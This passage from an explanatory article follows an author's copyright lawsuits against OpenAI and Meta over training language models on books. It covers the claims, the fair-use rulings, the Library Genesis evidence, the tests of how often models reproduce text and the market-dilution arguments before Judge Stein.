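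The second count was vicarious infringement, which holds a company liable for infringement that it could have controlled and that it profits from. The lawyers claimed that every output of the models was an infringing derivative work. Taken literally, this would mean that ChatGPT infringes the copyright in *Ararat* even when it writes something unrelated to the novel, such as a recipe.

The plaintiffs based their third count on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that restricts the removal of "copyright-management information" such as a book's title, its author's name and the copyright notice. They argued that training does not preserve this information, so the companies had removed it on purpose. They also said that ChatGPT had never reproduced any of it. Yet the first sentence of the *Ararat* summary gives the title, Golden's name and the year of publication.

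The plaintiffs added an accusation against Meta to this count. Someone leaked Llama onto the internet in March 2023, and Meta then demanded that the website GitHub take down a tool for downloading it, saying it owned the copyright in the models. According to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, this claim was false because Meta had made the models out of other people's books.

The other three counts, under California law, were unfair competition, which included deceiving consumers about whose work the products depended on; negligence, for failing to take reasonable care with the authors' books; and unjust enrichment, for keeping profits from the authors' labour. All three rest mainly on the companies' use of the books for training without permission.

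The plaintiffs asked for a jury trial, a permanent injunction and damages, including statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of how much an author lost. That was useful to Golden, who would have struggled to show that a particular reader had used ChatGPT instead of buying *Ararat*.

### The Authors Guild and Stephen King

The Authors Guild, the largest association of professional writers in the United States, applauded Golden and the other four plaintiffs by name and offered to help if they asked. Its statement is dated 29 June 2023, eight days before Golden sued, so the Guild must have added him later. The Guild called the use of books without consent or payment "blatantly unfair", whatever a court might decide about its legality. It also said many authors were already losing income from journalism and business writing because companies used AI instead, and warned of a flood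 of AI-generated material. The Authors Guild (2026) has since become a plaintiff against OpenAI too.

Stephen King disagreed, at least about his own books. In August 2023, after *The Atlantic* had reported that they were in Books3, he wrote in the magazine that he would not forbid computers to learn from his stories even if he could. He compared trying to forbid it to King Canute ordering back the tide. He did not argue that a company could use Golden's novels without permission. King is also one of the best-selling novelists alive and has less to fear from cheap competition than most of the Guild's members. But in the suit against Meta, Golden asked to represent US copyright owners whose work had gone into Llama, whether they objected or not. That would include King if Meta had used his books, unless he opted out.

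## What have the courts decided about his claims?

No judge has yet found that OpenAI or Meta infringed Golden's copyrights. He lost his main claim against Meta in June 2025. The suit against OpenAI has moved from California to New York, where he is one of thirteen authors suing by name. The judge there has not yet ruled on the main question. Both companies rely on fair use, the US copyright rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

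### How a judge decides whether copying is fair

A reviewer who quotes a paragraph of *Ararat* copies it without asking Golden, and the law allows this. The copyright statute tells judges to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts
- how much of the work the copier took
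- the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Purpose and market effect usually matter most. Judges call a use "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. In the best-known example involving books, Google scanned millions of them without permission for a search tool that showed users only short snippets. The federal appeals court in New York held in 2015 that this was fair use. Even a determined searcher could piece together no more than 16 percent of a book. In 2024 the same court ruled against the Internet Archive, which let people read whole books for free.

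Fair use is a defence, so the company that did the copying has to prove it. Either side can ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. A judge may grant it when the facts that matter are not in real dispute.

### How Golden lost to Meta

In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed most of the suit against Meta. He could not see how Llama itself was an adaptation of anyone's book, and the plaintiffs had not identified any output that resembled their writing. The claim that Meta had copied the books to train Llama remained, as Meta had not asked him to dismiss it.

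More authors joined the suit against Meta, including Ta-Nehisi Coates and Andrew Sean Greer, bringing the total to thirteen. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Faces Copyright Reckoning in Authors' Generative AI Case* (2025), it was the first of dozens of such suits to reach summary judgment. By then the authors had also accused Meta of downloading their books from Library Genesis, a shadow library.

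Chhabria ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025. He had no serious doubt that the training was highly transformative, because the authors wrote their books for people to read and Meta used them to build a tool that can produce many kinds of text. He thought Meta had good reason to copy whole books for this. He also refused to treat the downloading as a separate wrong, since Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama.

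The authors could still have won by proving harm to their market, and they offered two theories. One was that Llama could repeat their text, but their own experts could not make it produce more than 50 words from any of the books, too little to substitute for a novel like *Ararat*. The other was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected this because copyright doesn't entitle authors to control the market for a transformative use. A company owes no fee for a fair use, so counting the missing fee as harm assumes that the use was unfair.

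Chhabria was much more interested in a third theory, market dilution. Under this theory, a model can harm authors by filling the market with competing books, even without copying their sentences. He wrote that companies training on copyrighted works are creating something that "often will dramatically undermine the market for those works". But the authors' lawyers had barely argued the point and had no evidence for it. He criticised them for this, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Denial v. OpenAI complaint* (2025) noted. His criticism covered both Joseph Saveri's firm and that of David Boies, who had joined the case. Five days after the ruling, Saveri's firm filed another suit against OpenAI, its tenth against AI companies.

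Some plaintiffs might have lost even with better lawyering. Chhabria doubted that AI-generated books would take many sales from well-known authors, whose readers look for them by name. He thought ordinary genre fiction was more vulnerable. Golden falls somewhere in between, because he has a following but a reader who wants any vampire novel has plenty of cheaper choices.

Golden had asked to represent thousands of copyright owners, but Chhabria had not certified a class, so the ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued. Another novelist could sue Meta over the same training and bring evidence of dilution, but Golden can't unless an appeals court revives his claim.

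In the one claim that survived, the authors allege that Meta distributed their books while downloading them by torrent, because a computer that downloads a file this way usually also uploads pieces of it to other users. Distribution is a separate exclusive right of the copyright owner, and Chhabria's ruling on training did not settle whether Meta had infringed it.

In June 2026 the authors asked to appeal. When OpenAI filed its arguments that September, it could cite only two courts that had ruled on training language models with books, and both were trial courts. They were the courts of Chhabria and his San Francisco colleague William Alsup, who had ruled on similar claims against Anthropic two days before Chhabria did. Alsup also found the training highly transformative, but he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated books. The law firm Duane Morris (2025),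 which follows these class actions, described the fair use rulings from Northern California as conflicting.

### How the OpenAI case reached New York

On 12 February 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed Golden's claims against OpenAI for vicarious infringement, removal of copyright information, negligence and unjust enrichment, along with part of his unfair competition claim. She let the plaintiffs rewrite some of these claims, according to Akin Gump's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed*. She also combined Golden's suit with those of Paul Tremblay and Michael Chabon. In July she dismissed the rest of the unfair competition claim because federal copyright law already covered the same conduct. That left only the direct infringement claim, which OpenAI had never asked her to dismiss.

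Meanwhile, the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others had sued OpenAI in New York. OpenAI asked for a single judge in Northern California to handle all the cases before trial, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) brought twelve cases together before Judge Sidney Stein in New York instead. The California authors had opposed bringing the cases together, but the move may help them because Chhabria's reasoning carries less weight in New York, where Stein must follow the appeals court that decided the Google and Internet Archive cases.

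In May the lawyers put Golden's suit in the same group as the Guild's, according to the *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025). Stein then told the authors to file one joint complaint, which they did in June. Its three counts are direct infringement, vicarious infringement, and contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping someone else to infringe. It also names Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, which Golden had not sued in 2023.

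Golden is still a named plaintiff. In September 2026 the Authors Guild listed him with the novelists John Grisham, George R.R. Martin, Jodi Picoult, David Baldacci, Michael Connelly, Sylvia Day, Jonathan Franzen and Andrew Sean Greer, the playwright David Henry Hwang, and the non-fiction writers Taylor Branch, Stacy Schiff and James Shapiro. Only Golden, Greer and Hwang are also among the thirteen plaintiffs in the Meta case. Silverman, Kadrey and Tremblay are not on the Guild's list.

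Stein issued two rulings on 27 October 2025. OpenAI had asked him to strike what it called a new "download claim", the allegation that downloading the books was itself infringement. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) refused, because the earlier complaints had already accused OpenAI of downloading books. The complaints he cited included Chabon's, which was nearly identical to Golden's. He struck the allegations about GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and other later models. Seven models remain in the case, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, all released by 2024.

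In the other ruling, Stein allowed the authors to claim that ChatGPT's answers can themselves infringe. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) summarises his view that a reasonable jury could find some answers substantially similar to the books. One of his examples was a summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Golden's lawyers had attached the summary of *Ararat* as evidence that OpenAI had trained on the novel, but on Stein's reasoning, a sufficiently detailed summary might itself be an infringing copy. He was only deciding whether the claim could go forward, and he left fair use for later.

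### Where the books came from

Both sides asked Stein for summary judgment in September 2026, after they had finished exchanging evidence that summer. In 2023, Golden's lawyers had worked out from file sizes that OpenAI's "Books2" collection came from shadow libraries, and had guessed that "Books1" was Project Gutenberg. The evidence showed that both collections came from Library Genesis, a shadow library. According to the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI's staff had called them "Libgen1" and "Libgen2", and the company changed the names before it published its paper on GPT-3.

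OpenAI acknowledges in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it used books from Library Genesis to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but says it didn't use them for the five later models. For this motion, it doesn't dispute that it trained some models on at least one of the 212 books in the case. OpenAI also says it deleted its Library Genesis files in the summer of 2022 because of legal concerns, a few months before it released ChatGPT.

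The authors want Stein to judge the downloading separately from the training. OpenAI could then lose on the downloads even if its training was fair use. They compare the company to teenagers who downloaded music in the 2000s to avoid paying for it. They also quote Alsup, who called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even when the copier later puts the copies to a transformative use. They make a separate claim about copies that they say OpenAI and Microsoft passed to each other.

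OpenAI replies that downloading and training are a single use because it downloaded the books only to train models. Google also had to scan books before it could make them searchable, and the appeals court did not treat the scanning as a separate act. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) goes further and calls the way a company obtained its copy "incidental" to a transformative use. But Google scanned library books, while OpenAI took copies from a site that had no right to offer them. Chhabria accepted the single-use argument for Meta, though the plaintiffs say that OpenAI, unlike Meta, also put the books to other uses. Of all the plaintiffs' arguments, the one that treats downloading as a separate use depends least on predictions about the book trade.

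### Does ChatGPT replace the books?

OpenAI describes training as a way to learn general patterns of language, which nobody owns. The authors answer that OpenAI wanted good prose so that its models could write well, including books that compete with theirs. They quote Tarun Gogineni, who led OpenAI's work on writing quality and described the displacement of authors as "acceptable economic disruption". Gogineni also tweeted in 2025 that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's series *A Song of Ice and Fire*. OpenAI had already released all seven models in the case by then, so the tweet is weaker evidence of why the company copied books years earlier.

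OpenAI's strongest figures show how rarely ChatGPT repeats text from the authors' books. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 14 verbatim or near-verbatim matches. Twelve were no longer than 32 words, and the longest was 122. The authors searched a sample of 108 million conversations and found 31 matches.

These rates are weak evidence that the model can't recite the books. Most people who open ChatGPT want help with an email or their homework and never mention any of these novels, so matches would be rare even if the model recited books on request. The plaintiffs' expert came closer to testing this, mostly by giving the models passages from the books and telling them to continue. He got matching text in about half a percent of 5.3 million attempts. The longest match was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, far more than the 50 words that experts got out of Llama,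 but it is only 0.6 percent of the novel and appears in Amazon's free sample. Only three excerpts were longer than 300 words, and all three came from one book by Martin. Nobody has shown that a reader could get a usable copy of a plaintiff's novel from ChatGPT.

The authors therefore rely heavily on market dilution, the argument that Chhabria said the Meta plaintiffs had neglected. They cite research showing that the number of new books surged after ChatGPT appeared, and that books with a lot of AI-generated text have reached the top of Kindle categories. One study found a "depressive effect" on sales of books by human authors. Much of the supporting evidence is blacked out in the public version of their argument.

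Gregory Leonard, an economist working for OpenAI, found no systematic decline in the plaintiffs' sales after the company launched its products, and no significant effect on prices. He also compared more than 100 of their books with books that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no significant difference in sales trends. That comparison is a poor test of dilution. If cheap AI-generated thrillers take readers away from thrillers in general, sales of both groups could fall together. His finding that the plaintiffs' own sales showed no systematic decline is harder to dispute. OpenAI says the plaintiffs have no sales analysis of their own and cannot identify anyone who bought an AI-generated book instead of one of theirs.

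How far this applies to Golden is unclear. OpenAI discusses testimony from Grisham, Martin, Franzen and Baldacci, much of it blacked out, but the public version never mentions Golden. It gives no sales figures for his books and doesn't say whether Leonard's comparison included any of them. Leonard left out some books because they hadn't sold enough, and such books may be the ones that cheap competition hurts most.

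OpenAI also argues that dilution shouldn't count even if the authors can prove it, because copyright protects a writer's expression but doesn't protect the writer from competitors. Alsup had taken this view, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. The comparison leaves out the speed and scale that worried Chhabria. OpenAI dismisses Chhabria's remarks as an aside, because he ruled for Meta anyway, and says they conflict with the law in New York.

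The authors have a better chance in New York with their argument about lost licence fees, which both California judges rejected. In 1994 the New York appeals court ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, partly because Texaco could have paid for a licence through an existing scheme. The authors say a market for training licences now exists too. OpenAI answers that a licence for any one book would cost more to negotiate than the book is worth as training data, and that authors cannot create a right to payment by selling licences for a use that is already fair. If Stein finds the training transformative, OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, because the appeals court did not think most of Texaco's copying was transformative.

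### Waiting for a ruling

On 6 November 2026 Stein accepted 56 briefs from people and organisations that are not parties to the case, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The US government filed one in favour of fair use, though its opinion doesn't bind Stein. OpenAI has quoted twenty of the briefs in its support, including the government's, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

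Some of OpenAI's supporters are more cautious than the company. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, the law professor Sag (2026) calls the training "profoundly transformative" and considers market dilution too speculative and collective a harm for a law about individual rights. But he accepts that "indirect expressive substitution", which OpenAI rejects altogether, may count as market harm in the right circumstances. He also accepts that it may matter whether a company had lawful access to the books.

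The two sides finished their written arguments in November. The next step is a hearing, which the court had not yet scheduled when the Authors Guild published *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) on 24 November. Stein can then rule for either side, or send the case to trial if he finds that material facts are still in dispute.
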